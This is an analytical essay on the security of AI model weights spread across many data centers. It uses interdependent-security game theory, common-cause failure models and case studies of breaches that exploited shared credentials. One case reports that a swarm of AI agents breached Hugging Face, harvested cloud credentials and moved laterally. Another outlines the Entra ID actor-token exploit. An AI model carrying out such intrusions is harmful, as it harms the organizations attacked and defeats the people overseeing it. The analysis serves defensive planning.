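A company that runs all its own sites can order the weakest one to improve. Getting the weakest site to improve is harder when several cloud companies hold the same model and each decides for itself how much to spend on security. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) analyzes this kind of problem in the airline industry. In December 1988 terrorists checked a bag containing a bomb in Malta, on an airline with minimal security procedures. The bag changed planes at Frankfurt and again at London, where it went onto Pan Am flight 103. Nobody inspected it at either airport, because staff at each assumed somebody had done so in Malta. The bomb exploded over Lockerbie, Scotland.

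Let p₁₁ be the probability that airline 1, without strict checks, loads a bomb that explodes on its own plane, p₂₁ the probability that a bomb arrives in a bag from airline 2, and L the loss. Strict checks catch everything that airline 1 loads itself, but airlines don't recheck transferred bags. If airline 2 is careful, strict checks pay off for airline 1 whenever they cost less than p₁₁L. If airline 2 is lax, they pay off only when they cost less than

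p₁₁(1 − p₂₁)L

Airline 1's checks now make a difference only when a bag from airline 2 doesn't destroy the plane anyway. In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, the loss is 1,000, and strict checks cost two airlines 85 each and a third, riskier airline 200. While the third airline is lax, checks are worth only 63 to each of the other two, so nobody invests. The expected losses are then 433 for each of the first two airlines and 352 for the third. If a regulator makes the third airline invest, checks become worth 90 to each of the others, so they invest too. All three are better off, since they pay only 85, 85 and 200.

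Cloud partners are in a similar position. A theft at one partner also hurts the others, because the model they sell is no longer exclusive, and a second theft adds little to the damage. A lax partner can therefore discourage a careful one, to a degree that depends on how attackers behave. If thefts at the two partners are independent and the lax one has a 2% chance of theft in a year, the value of the careful partner's effort falls by only 2%. If the attacker goes to the weaker partner, that value can fall to zero.

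Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft succeeds in a given year with a probability of 2% at a lax partner and 0.2% at a careful one. Partners A and B both start out lax, and only A improves. If thefts at the two partners are independent, the probability of at least one theft falls from 4.0% to 2.2%, so A's spending reduces the risk. If a single attacker makes one attempt a year and always picks the weaker partner, the probability stays at 2%. It falls to 0.2% only when B improves too, so the whole reduction appears to come from B's spending.

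Heal and Kunreuther compare this shift to burglars skipping a house with an alarm to rob another. They argue that the shift gives the remaining lax airlines a stronger reason to invest, because attackers are more likely to choose them. Grossklags and colleagues model a similar case, the "weakest target" game, in which the attacker harms only the least protected player. In weight theft, the attacker picks the weakest partner, as in the weakest-target game, but the theft harms the others too, as in the weakest-link model.

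Grossklags and colleagues also let each player spend money on protection, which makes a successful attack less likely, or on *self-insurance*, such as keeping backups, which makes the loss smaller. In their weakest-link game, full protection by everyone becomes unattainable if even one player finds self-insurance cheaper than protection. Backups don't help against theft, but a cloud company can limit its loss by selling the models of several developers, so that losing one hurts less, or by negotiating a contract that caps what it owes after a theft.

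Doubt about the others has a similar effect. If, for illustration, each partner has an independent 5% chance of neglecting its security, the chance that at least one does is 14% with 3 partners and 46% with 12. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that in a large group "the slightest rumor" that one player may defect can make all of them give up on protection. This applies most directly to players who can move freely between protection and self-insurance. A large cloud company would keep protecting its data centers because it has many other customers' secrets to guard, but it might drop the extra measures that only weights need.

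Bearing only part of the loss from a theft probably weakens a partner's incentive to invest in security more than other partners' carelessness does. For example, an extra safeguard might cost a partner $2 million a year and lower the probability of theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the partner $50 million in lost sales and the developer $2 billion, the safeguard is worth $0.5 million to the partner and $20 million to the developer. The partner won't buy it on its own, even if every other partner is careful.

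### What contracts and audits change

A developer can close this gap by paying for a cloud partner's safeguard, requiring it in the contract or refusing to hand over the weights. Varian's analysis of liability suggests how to write the contract. Under total effort, the best rule is to fine the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply an amount equal to everyone else's losses. Simple liability doesn't work under the weakest-link rule, because if partner B had to compensate partner A in full after any theft, A would lose nothing and have no reason to guard its own site.

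Varian therefore recommends a *negligence rule* for weakest links. The contract sets a standard of care. After a theft, a partner that met the standard owes nothing, and a partner that fell short pays the others' losses. In the example of companies A and B, the standard would be the level of effort at which the failure probability is 1.7%. Without the rule, B would stop at 5%. Under the rule, B would bear A's losses as well as its own if it fell short, so it would gain from every extra unit of effort up to the standard. Neither company would gain by going beyond it.

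For this to work, somebody has to know whether a partner met the standard. That may be hard to establish after a theft, especially since identical copies don't show which partner leaked them. An audit before a theft avoids part of this difficulty, reassures careful partners that their effort isn't wasted, and raises the floor in the formula for the expected minimum. However, an audit shows only a site's condition on the day of the visit, and its security can decline afterwards.

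The developer can start with only some of its partners. Heal and Kunreuther look for the smallest group of firms whose investment would lead all the others to invest. They find that this group consists of the firms whose lax security harms others most and that, under their assumptions, it is also the cheapest group to persuade. In their three-airline example, a payment of slightly more than 38 would persuade the third airline to invest first, and each of the other two would then save 348. This is a reason for the developer to deal first with the partner that exposes the others most, even if raising that partner's security budget would cost the most.

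### One owner with many sites

A developer can set the same security standard at all its own sites without having to persuade separate parties. But the weakest-link rule still makes security more expensive as the number of sites grows. Chowdhury et al. (2016) model a contest in which attackers have the advantage of needing only one success, while every defender has to succeed. In every equilibrium, only one attacker is active, while all the defenders are active and make the same effort.

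Let V be the value of the weights to the company and c the cost of one unit of effort at one site. Extra effort at only one site doesn't reduce the risk, so the company has to buy it at all K sites, and it stops when V·P′(x) = Kc. With the same curve as before, the failure probability is then Kc/V. If V is 3,000 times c, this is 0.1% with 3 sites and 0.4% with 12. Even a company that controls every site and makes them all equally strong would accept four times the risk with four times the sites, because each further reduction costs four times as much.

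The result changes if the new sites make the weights more valuable. If each new site adds as much value as the existing ones did, V grows in proportion to K and the failure probability stays at 0.1%, which matches Varian's finding for identical parties. The result also changes if some defense costs don't grow with the number of sites. A company has to pay for guards, cameras and disk disposal at every site, but it can write its serving software and key service once and use them at all twelve. Strong shared defenses are therefore much cheaper per site than strong local ones, but they leave every site relying on the same code.

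## The model in which shared software and credentials fail everywhere at once

When every site runs the same code and accepts the same administrator logins, one flaw or one stolen password can open all of them. Reliability engineers have long studied a similar problem, called *common-cause failure*, in which a single event disables all of a machine's backup parts. According to an old International Atomic Energy Agency safety guide, most nuclear power plant assessments completed shortly before its publication found that such failures contributed significantly to the estimated frequency of core damage.

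Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, splits the shared cause into a *root cause*, the reason an item failed, and a *coupling factor*, the reason several items failed. He writes that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, installation staff, maintenance staff, procedures or location. If a thief finds a flaw in the program that loads a model's weights, the flaw is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that all twelve sites run that program.

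Zio (2025) illustrates how wrong a calculation can be when it leaves out a shared cause of failure. Suppose a component fails with probability 0.2 and a system works as long as one of its components does. If fifteen components fail independently, the probability that they all fail is about 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹. But if all fifteen draw on one power supply that fails with probability 10⁻⁵, the system's failure probability is about 300,000 times that, and adding a sixteenth component would make no noticeable difference.

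### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to include a shared cause takes one extra number. Let λ be the rate at which an item fails from any cause. Some failures come from causes that affect only that item, at a rate λ_I, and the rest come from a cause that disables every item at once, at a rate λ_C:

λ = λ_I + λ_C

β = λ_C / λ

The *beta factor* β is the fraction of an item's failures that come from the shared cause. It is also the probability that, when one item has failed, all the others have failed for the same reason.

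Now let p be an item's total probability of failure. The shared cause strikes with probability βp, and each item fails by itself with probability (1 − β)p. All K items fail either because the shared cause strikes or because each one happens to fail separately, so for small p:

P(all K fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]^K

*Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of lecture notes with the same title as Rausand's, works through a system of ten components that each fail with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. With a β of 1%, meaning that a shared event accounts for 1% of each component's failure probability, the chance is about 10⁻⁴, which is 10¹⁶ times as high. Doubling the number of components to twenty would cut the independent figure to 10⁻⁴⁰ and leave the other at about 10⁻⁴.

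Engineers usually choose β by judgment because they have little data. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, uses a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions about factors such as physical separation, training and maintenance. According to Rausand, the answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for signal-processing electronics, and 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the final action.

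Software can have a much higher β. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues studied shared software failures in nuclear control systems in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis* (2022). They point out that redundant components with identical software contain identical defects. They started from a hardware method in which β could not exceed 0.3 and widened its range to between 0.001 and 0.999. A defect causes a failure only under particular operating conditions, so components with different inputs or maintenance may not all fail together. Thieves can often create those conditions on purpose at whichever site they choose, which weakens that protection.

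### A thief needs only one site

An operator who wants to stay in business worries about all twelve sites failing together. An operator who wants to keep a secret worries about any one of them failing. In the same model, the probability of at least one breach is

P(at least one) ≈ βp + K(1 − β)p

The table compares the two for 12 sites, each with an invented 0.2% chance of a breach in a year.

| Share of a site's risk that is common to all (β) | All 12 breached | At least one breached |
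|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 × 10⁻³³ | 2.4% |
| 1% | 0.002% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 0.18% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Raising β makes the loss of all sites more likely and the loss of at least one site less likely. A β of 10%, which would undermine the case for backups in a power plant, barely changes the risk of theft. Sharing software and credentials reduces that risk substantially only when they account for most of each site's exposure.

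The expected number of breached sites is 0.024 a year in every row. Over 500 years, that is 12 separate breaches at one site each if β is zero, or one breach that opens all 12 sites if β is 100%. Shaffer and Voicu describe the same effect for computers behind a single vulnerable gateway, where correlated exposure leaves the expected number of events unchanged but groups them into clusters. A cluster of 12 breaches harms the owner of the weights about as much as a single breach.

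We can bound the risk without knowing how the sites depend on each other. Let pᵢ be the yearly probability of a breach at site i. Then:

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K

The lower bound holds because a breach at the riskiest site is enough on its own to count. The upper bound holds because adding the probabilities counts every year with a breach at least once, and counts a year more than once when several sites have breaches. The risk equals the sum only if two sites never have breaches in the same year. It equals the largest pᵢ only if every breach elsewhere happens in a year when the riskiest site also has one.

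For 12 identical sites, the upper bound is 12 times the lower bound. The gap is smaller if one site is much riskier than the rest. In the earlier illustration, with eleven sites at 0.2% and one at 3%, the overall risk lies between 3% and 5.2% regardless of what the sites share. An operator with one very weak site therefore learns little from studying how failures are correlated across sites, and should repair or close the weak one.

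The same bounds apply to Shaffer and Voicu's web framework, which has fifteen flaws at 2% each. The lower bound is 2%, the upper bound is 30%, and the independent formula gives 26%. Shaffer and Voicu suggest taking the largest probability within each software component and treating only separate components as independent. For weights, a similar shortcut would assign one probability of a software break-in to each group of sites that share a software stack, then combine the groups as if they were independent. This shortcut could understate the risk, since a framework with fifteen flaws is probably somewhat more exposed than one with a single flaw.

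These comparisons keep each site's p constant while the correlation changes, which a real company can't do. If a company replaces separate login systems at twelve sites with a single shared one, breaches become more correlated, but the chance of a breach at each site also changes. The shared system might be better than the twelve it replaced, or it might give thieves a new way in. Rausand makes a related criticism of the beta-factor model. The model holds the total failure rate constant, so reducing the shared failures appears to increase the independent ones.

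### Adding the shared layer to the sites

Rausand describes an alternative, the *C-factor model*, in which the shared failures come on top of the independent ones: λ = λ_I + C·λ_I. Reducing the shared failures then reduces the total. The same idea gives a simple model of weight theft. Let c be the hazard from the shared layer and h the hazard that each site adds by itself:

H = c + Kh

The formula resembles the earlier one for accidents and targeted attackers, but here the constant term comes from what the sites share. If c is 2% a year and h is 0.2%, both invented figures, the total changes as follows.

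| Sites (K) | Hazard from the sites (Kh) | Total hazard (H) | Yearly probability of theft | Share from the shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 91% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 67% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 50% |
| 12 | 2.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 45% |
| 50 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 11.3% | 17% |

The two sources of risk are equal at ten sites, the *crossover count* K* = c/h. Another site hardly changes the total when there are far fewer sites than K*, but the total grows almost in proportion to the number of sites when there are far more. Doubling the number of sites multiplies the hazard by 1.09 for a company with one site, by 1.5 for a company with ten and by 1.91 for a company with a hundred.

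The company can also use the crossover count to compare closing sites with improving the shared layer. Halving c removes one percentage point of hazard, as much as closing five sites. Closing six of twelve sites lowers the total from 4.4% to 3.2%, and closing eleven lowers it to 2.2%. Closures can't bring it below c, because the last site still depends on the shared layer. Closing a site also creates a temporary risk, since somebody has to wipe or destroy every disk in the building.

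The crossover count can be read directly from the reliability models. It equals Rausand's C, and in terms of the beta factor it is

K* = β / (1 − β)

A β of 10%, the top of the range that Rausand gives for IEC 61508, puts the crossover at about 0.1 sites. The shared layer then adds less risk than a single site does, and the risk of theft grows almost linearly with the number of sites from the start. A crossover at ten sites requires a β of 91%, and a β of 99% puts it at 99 sites. Whether risk grows with the number of sites therefore depends largely on whether weight theft is more like the failure of a sensor or the failure of identical software. Someone who expects thieves to bribe technicians or carry out disks should assume a low β, while someone who expects them to steal an administrator's credentials should assume a high one.

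A company could estimate K* from its own incidents. Suppose it has 12 sites and has recorded 40 serious intrusions, 30 confined to one site and 10 through the shared layer. If both kinds are equally likely to end with the loss of the weights, the shared layer accounts for a third as much hazard as all 12 sites together, so K* is 4 sites. If an intrusion through the shared layer is five times as likely to end that way, K* is 20. The counts will also be small. In discussing a method that the British nuclear industry uses to set β, Rausand notes that common-cause failures are so rare that statistically significant results are hard to obtain.

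Some groups of sites share things that the other sites don't. Shorthill and colleagues consider three components that follow the same procedures, two of which are also in the same location. In the ordinary beta-factor model, either one component fails or all of them do, so they use a modified version that lets a component belong to several groups, each with its own β. A data center can likewise belong to the group of all sites, the group on one cloud and the group in one country. Each group adds one term to the hazard, however many sites are in it.

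### An exact duplicate of a site

It isn't always obvious whether a risk belongs in c or in h. To decide, suppose a company builds an exact duplicate of one of its sites, with the same chips, software version, settings and remote administrators, and installs every update at both sites at the same moment. Which ways of stealing the weights does the duplicate add?

A duplicate site adds no new software flaw, because it runs the same serving program as the original. If that program has a weakness that a thief can exploit over the internet, the thief can attack either site. The duplicate also adds no new central login to steal, because the same administrators use the same accounts.

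A duplicate site that shares the original's software and credentials still adds a building with its own doors, loading dock and discarded disks, and guards and technicians whom somebody could bribe or threaten. If it is in another country, it also adds a government that can order the people there to hand over keys or equipment. A duplicate in the same country adds little risk of that kind, since the government could already use its powers at the original site. If a spy tampers with one shipment of servers, only the site that receives it is at risk, but a flaw planted in the chip's design is present at both sites.

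Suppose, again with invented figures, that a site's 0.2% hazard consists of 0.05% for the building, 0.1% for local staff and 0.05% for the host country. A second building next door with the same staff adds 0.05%, a building elsewhere in the same country with new staff adds 0.15%, and a site in a new country adds the full 0.2%. Twelve separately staffed sites in four countries have a combined hazard of 2.0% rather than 2.4%, because each country's hazard counts only once. The crossover count therefore depends on where the new sites are as well as how many there are.

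Real sites also stop being exact duplicates. A technician replaces a failed part with a different model, or one site postpones an update because a large customer is in the middle of a job. Each difference moves some risk from c to h, because a thief may find a weakness at one site that the others don't have. Good deployment tools reduce these differences, but they are part of the shared layer, and anyone who takes control of them can change the software at every site.

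### Monoculture and diversity

The obvious remedy for a flaw that affects every site is to run different software at different sites. The best-known argument for this is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists on Microsoft's dominance. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was a trade group that had warned about software monopolies during the antitrust proceedings against Microsoft. When the report appeared, Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States.

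Geer and colleagues argue that a *monoculture* of identical computers lets one attack spread to all of them. The Nimda and Slammer worms moved quickly between Windows machines because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Backup computers protect against random faults but not against an attack that can reach every computer with the same weakness. To limit such attacks, Geer and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of computer and operating system, just as a farmer grows several crops so that one blight doesn't destroy them all.

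Their concern is keeping society functioning after an attack. If half of the computers survive, hospitals and power companies can still operate. Weights are different, because once a thief has copied them, the owner gains nothing from the eleven sites that the thief didn't enter.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 12 sites and that thieves have a 1% chance each year of obtaining an exploit that works against any given software stack. If every site runs the same stack, the chance that all 12 are breached is 1%, and so is the chance that at least one is. If the company instead runs three unrelated stacks at four sites each, the chance that all 12 are breached drops to one in a million, but the chance that at least one is breached rises to 3.0%. The expected number of breached sites is 0.12 in both cases. Three stacks are therefore better for a company worried about an outage, but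 one is better if it worries only about losing the weights.

Geer and colleagues treat unique, valuable systems, such as the computers that control air traffic, as a separate case. They write that these systems are easy to identify, so society can concentrate its defenses around them. A set of weights at a dozen sites is closer to such a target than to millions of home computers. For the same money, a company can have one team examine one stack very carefully or split the team among three. Specialists who know a single stack well could lower its 1% figure, but this may not make up for having every site depend on that stack.

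Simulations of software diversity mostly measure how much of a network is compromised, which makes their results harder to apply to weight theft. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, modeled a network of 2,003 computers and an attacker with an exploit for every flaw. In one experiment, moving about half of the computers from an operating system with a 20% chance of being vulnerable to one with a 40% chance raised the share of compromised applications from 36.9% to 45.1%. In another, moving about half of the computers to a browser with half the chance of being vulnerable lowered the share from 40.8% to 38.9%. The researchers conclude that diversity improves security only if the added software is of better quality than what it replaces.

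If a thief needs to breach only one site, moving some sites to safer software can raise the risk of theft while others still run the old software. Suppose a company's software stack has a 1% chance of a working exploit, and the company moves half of its sites to a new stack with a 0.5% chance. The average site is safer, but the chance of losing the weights through software rises from 1% to about 1.5%, because an exploit for either stack is enough. The chance falls to 0.5% only when every site has moved, so a slow migration prolongs the added risk.

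Different products can also contain the same flaws, since programmers tend to make similar mistakes and often reuse the same libraries. Chen and colleagues define the correlation between N versions of a program as 1 − M/N, where M is the number of distinct exploits an attacker would need to break all of them. If four exploits are enough for ten versions, the correlation is 0.6. As it rises, the attacker needs fewer exploits to take the whole network, which is worse for an operator who wants some computers to survive. But correlation can also lower the chance of weight theft. If a company runs four stacks with only two distinct weaknesses between them, each with a 1% chance of letting thieves in, the chance that they can enter somewhere is 2.0%, compared with 3.9% for four separate weaknesses.

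Diversity helps keep a secret when a thief has to defeat several barriers in a row. Suppose two barriers protect the weights at every site, such as an isolated server and a separate key service, and each lets through 1% of attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If both run on the same operating system and have the same administrators, β might be 10%, and the success rate rises to 0.11%, about eleven times as high. The textbook example of ten components applies here because the thief needs all the barriers at one site to fail. The company can get this protection without additional stacks by installing the same pair of different barriers at every site.

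A defender can also switch between versions of programs over time, which Chen, Cam and Xu (2021) simulated in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity*. Switching on a schedule improved security only when the defender did it often and across much of the network, which is expensive. Switching in response to a detected attack worked much better in most cases. They caution that the findings may depend on their settings. Switching after detection protects weights only if the company notices the intruder before the complete file has left.

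### Whether the shared layer grows with the company

So far, c has stayed at 2% while K changed. That is convenient but probably wrong, because a company that adds sites often adds software stacks and administrators too. A fuller version separates them:

H = c₀ + S·s + A·a + K·h

S is the number of software stacks, and each stack adds a hazard of s. A is the number of central administrators, and each administrator adds a hazard of a. The constant c₀ covers fixed hazards, such as theft of the master signing key.

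Suppose a company with 12 sites has two stacks at 0.3% each, twelve central administrators at 0.05% each and a c₀ of 0.8%. The shared layer then adds up to 2%, and the total hazard is 4.4%. If the company doubles to 24 sites with the same stacks and administrators, the hazard rises to 6.8%. If the stacks and administrators double as well, it rises to 8.0%. In the second case, each site effectively adds 0.3% instead of 0.2%, and only 0.8% stays constant. The crossover count therefore falls from ten sites to fewer than three, although the hazard at 12 sites is 4.4% in both cases.

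A new stack can add more risk than its own s, because the same engineers now have more software to keep up to date. In Shaffer and Voicu's fit, the hazard from a newly public flaw accumulates roughly as time to the power 0.6, so if a second stack doubles the time the team needs to install a fix, each flaw accumulates about 1.5 times as much hazard. If each stack has as many flaws as the original did, the total hazard roughly triples. Hiring a second team avoids the delay but gives more people powerful access.

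It is less clear whether frequent releases raise c, because each release can introduce a flaw at every site but releases also deliver fixes. Outside suppliers add flaws even when a company changes its own code slowly. Shaffer and Voicu count more than 48,000 publicly cataloged flaws in 2025 and cite a median forecast of 65,632 for 2026. They attribute the trend mainly to AI-assisted discovery and to an expansion of the program that catalogs flaws, so not all of the increase is new danger. The part of c that comes from suppliers' flaws would rise even at a company with a single site.

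Adding sites can also reduce the risk from shared systems. A company pays for shared defenses only once, so one with 50 sites can justify a more expensive login system than one with three. The extra sites don't necessarily make the shared layer a more attractive target either. A criminal who wants to disrupt the service gains more from a login that opens 50 sites than from one that opens three, but a thief who only wants the weights needs to get into just one site.

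The sites can still affect how dangerous a shared break-in is. A thief with a central administrator's login has to move terabytes out of some building, and can choose the one with the poorest monitoring. Let g be the hazard of a break-in to the shared layer and e the chance that a particular site fails to stop the transfer. If the thief can try every site without raising the alarm, the hazard of theft through the shared layer is

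c = g[1 − (1 − e)^K]

With an invented g of 10% and e of 5%, c is 2.6% with 6 sites and 4.6% with 12, and it cannot exceed 10%. c grows with the number of sites only if they have separate weaknesses. If they all apply the same monitoring rules in the same way, the transfer succeeds everywhere or nowhere, and c stays at 0.5% for any number of sites.

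## Cases in which one stolen key or credential opened many systems

The 10% hazard of a break-in to the shared layer was invented. Real breaches can't provide the true figure for an AI company, but they show what intruders have done with a key that many systems accepted. Two counts matter in each case. The *reach* of a key is everything an intruder could open with it, and the *entries* are the systems that investigators know the intruder opened.

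### A Microsoft signing key, 2023

When a person logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a *token*, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Other services check the signature instead of asking for the password again, so anyone who holds the signing key can make a valid pass for any user. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to investigate major incidents, describes in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) what happened when a Chinese espionage group obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys.

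Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. It planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. Staff replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when they stopped replacing them because the procedure had contributed to a major outage. No alarm warned anyone that an old key was still valid. A separate flaw made Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, accept tokens signed with the consumer key. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group full access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

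The group entered mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. It kept access to some of them for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The State Department found the intrusion because it paid extra for logs that record each access to a mailbox, and its analysts had written their own alert for unusual access. Microsoft, which had not noticed the intrusion, cancelled the key on 24 June 2023, eight days after the department warned it.

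Microsoft's investigators tested 46 hypotheses about the theft, but when the Board finished its review, they still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft suspects, without direct evidence, that the theft is linked to a 2021 intrusion in which the same group entered its corporate network through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had just bought.

### An update from SolarWinds, 2020

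Intruders can also spread through software that many organizations trust. SolarWinds, an American company, sold a network-monitoring program called Orion. Hackers got into the system that built Orion and hid a back door in updates that SolarWinds signed and released between March and June 2020. The US government later identified the hackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version of Orion. In February 2021 the White House said the hackers had gone on to enter nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the back door in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools, about nine months after the first infected update.

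### A flaw that a researcher reported, 2025

Each organization that uses Entra ID, Microsoft's current identity system, has its own area, called a *tenant*. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to act as any user, including an administrator with full powers, in almost any tenant. He explains the method in *One Token to rule them all*.

Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act on behalf of users, and Mollema could request one in his own test tenant. An old interface for managing Entra ID checked that the token was genuine but didn't check which tenant it came from. He could therefore send his own token with another organization's identifier and the internal number of one of its users. Tenant identifiers are public, and Microsoft had assigned the user numbers in sequence, so an attacker could guess a valid one within minutes or hours.

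An attacker could have found these numbers more quickly through guest accounts. When a user from one organization is a guest in another, the guest record contains the user's number in their home organization. An attacker could therefore have used each tenant they opened to get the numbers for opening others, with two requests per tenant. Mollema estimates that an attacker could have collected enough numbers within minutes to enter most tenants. He tested the steps only in tenants where he had permission.

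Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. Its entry in the public catalog of software flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives it the maximum severity of 10 and records a proof of concept but no attacks. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. A victim could not have checked, because requesting these tokens and using them to read a directory left no trace in the victim's logs. Changes to the directory were logged, but they looked like the work of a legitimate administrator.

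An attacker in the public cloud probably couldn't have used the flaw to enter Microsoft's national clouds, which are separate installations for certain governments and countries. Mollema had no access to one, but he notes that they use their own signing keys. He thinks the attack would probably have worked between tenants inside one national cloud. Separate keys limit how much a thief can reach with one of them, but if a company puts the same weights behind each of several keys, stealing any one of those keys could expose the weights.

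### Stolen application credentials, 2025 and 2026

Many companies give outside programs standing permission to use their data. Drift, a sales chat program from Salesloft, held tokens that gave it access to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where businesses keep records of their own clients. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that intruders used these tokens to export large amounts of data from 8 August 2025 or earlier until at least 18 August. Salesloft later said that the intruders had first got into its account at the code-hosting service GitHub and from there into Drift's cloud systems, where they took the tokens.

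Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to the news site CyberScoop. The intruders also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that their owners had connected to Drift. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token. Larsen and colleagues judge that the intruders mainly wanted more credentials, since they searched the exported data for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data company Snowflake.

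The largest comparable cloud case of 2026 involved ConnectWise, which sells software to the outside IT firms that smaller companies hire. Its Cloud Backup program copies a client's email and files from Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office service. An administrator at each client approves the program once, and it then signs in by itself. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that a single credential worked at every client that had approved the program. ConnectWise hasn't explained how the credential was stolen, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026).

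On 15 October 2026, between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, the thief signed in to one tenant after another, a few seconds apart and in a fixed order. Huntress, a security company that monitors many small businesses, noticed the program signing in from a hosting company's address instead of from Microsoft's cloud as usual. Huntress confirmed entries to 162 tenants and later found almost 1,000 with sign-in activity from the same address. More than 300 of those sign-ins had succeeded. ConnectWise shut off the program's access at 05:00 UTC on 17 October, according to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*.

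Cancelling the credential didn't undo the changes the intruders had made. In one tenant, they had a related ConnectWise program grant itself full administrator rights and add new credentials, valid until 2028, to two other trusted programs. Anyone holding those credentials could have come back after the first one was cancelled. Huntress found and removed the credential added to its own program.

### Two companies that run AI models, 2026

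The intrusions at Fireworks AI in October 2026 also began with credentials and a shared provider. Greig adds that the intruders were a well-known criminal group seeking money, and that the intrusions also affected some customers of Notion, a workplace software company that used Fireworks. A company can therefore lose data through a supplier's supplier that it did not choose.

In July 2026, an attacker uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads and ran code on one machine. The attacker then took control of the server, collected the cloud credentials stored on it and moved into other internal clusters, all within a weekend (The Indian Express, *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*). Hugging Face detected the attack itself, with a system that uses an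 AI model to read server logs, and found no tampering with public models. OpenAI concluded later that month that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026).

The attacker at Hugging Face went from one credential to the next, with no master key that opened everything. Each step depended on somebody having left a credential somewhere the previous step gave access to. A weight thief would probably have to do something more like this than like the single sweep through ConnectWise's clients.

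### Snowflake, where each victim lost its own password

A 2024 campaign that needed no shared key potentially exposed about 165 Snowflake customers. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that the criminals used passwords that malware had collected from computers Snowflake didn't own. Some were several years old, according to CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, wrote that the campaign did not result from any "particularly novel or sophisticated tool, technique, or procedure", as SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes it. The earliest signs date from 14 April, and Mandiant had identified several victims by 14 May.

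The ConnectWise intruder needed one stolen credential to reach 162 confirmed tenants, while the Snowflake criminals needed a working password for each of 165 customers. A Snowflake customer that replaced its old passwords and required a second proof of identity was safe, whatever the others did. No setting in an organization's own tenant would have stopped Mollema's method. In the additive model, risks that each customer can prevent, as at Snowflake, belong to the separate sites, and risks like those from Mollema's method and the ConnectWise credential belong to the shared layer.

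Even the Snowflake customers shared a weakness, because Snowflake didn't require everyone to use a second proof of identity, though it said in June 2024 that it was planning to. That requirement could have made all the separate passwords much less useful, so a company with twelve separately run sites may be able to lower the risk at each with one central decision.

### Why intruders entered so few of the systems within reach

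| Case | Within reach | Known entries | Length of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Fewer than 18,000 customers with the infected update | 9 US agencies and about 100 companies | About nine months before discovery |
| Microsoft key, 2023 | Essentially any Exchange Online account | 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts | At least six weeks |
| Snowflake, 2024 | Customers whose passwords the criminals held | About 165 potentially exposed | Several weeks |
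| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Almost every tenant | None known | Fixed three days after the report |
| Drift, 2025 | Customers that had connected the program | More than 700 potentially affected | At least ten days |
| ConnectWise, 2026 | Tenants that had approved the program | 162 confirmed; more than 300 successful sign-ins | About two days |

The entries don't all measure the same thing. The White House counted organizations in which the hackers had gone beyond the first back door, while Google's 700 includes organizations that might have lost nothing. Huntress counted sign-ins, and a successful sign-in doesn't prove that the intruder copied anything.

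A simple rule explains much of the gap between reach and entries. Suppose entering victim i is worth vᵢ to the intruder, costs an effort e and carries a chance d that somebody notices and cancels the key. Let W be everything the intruder still hopes to gain with the key. Entering victim i then pays only if

vᵢ > e + dW

With invented figures, if the key is still worth 1,000 and each break-in has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, the expected loss per break-in is 5. A victim therefore has to be worth more than 5 plus the effort. A spy who wants to keep reading a few ministers' mail for months will leave millions of other accounts alone. Microsoft believes the espionage group limited itself in this way, weighing what it wanted to collect against the chance of detection. When Microsoft cancelled the key, the group almost immediately began sending deceptive emails to get back into the same mailboxes,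 so it evidently cared about those particular people.

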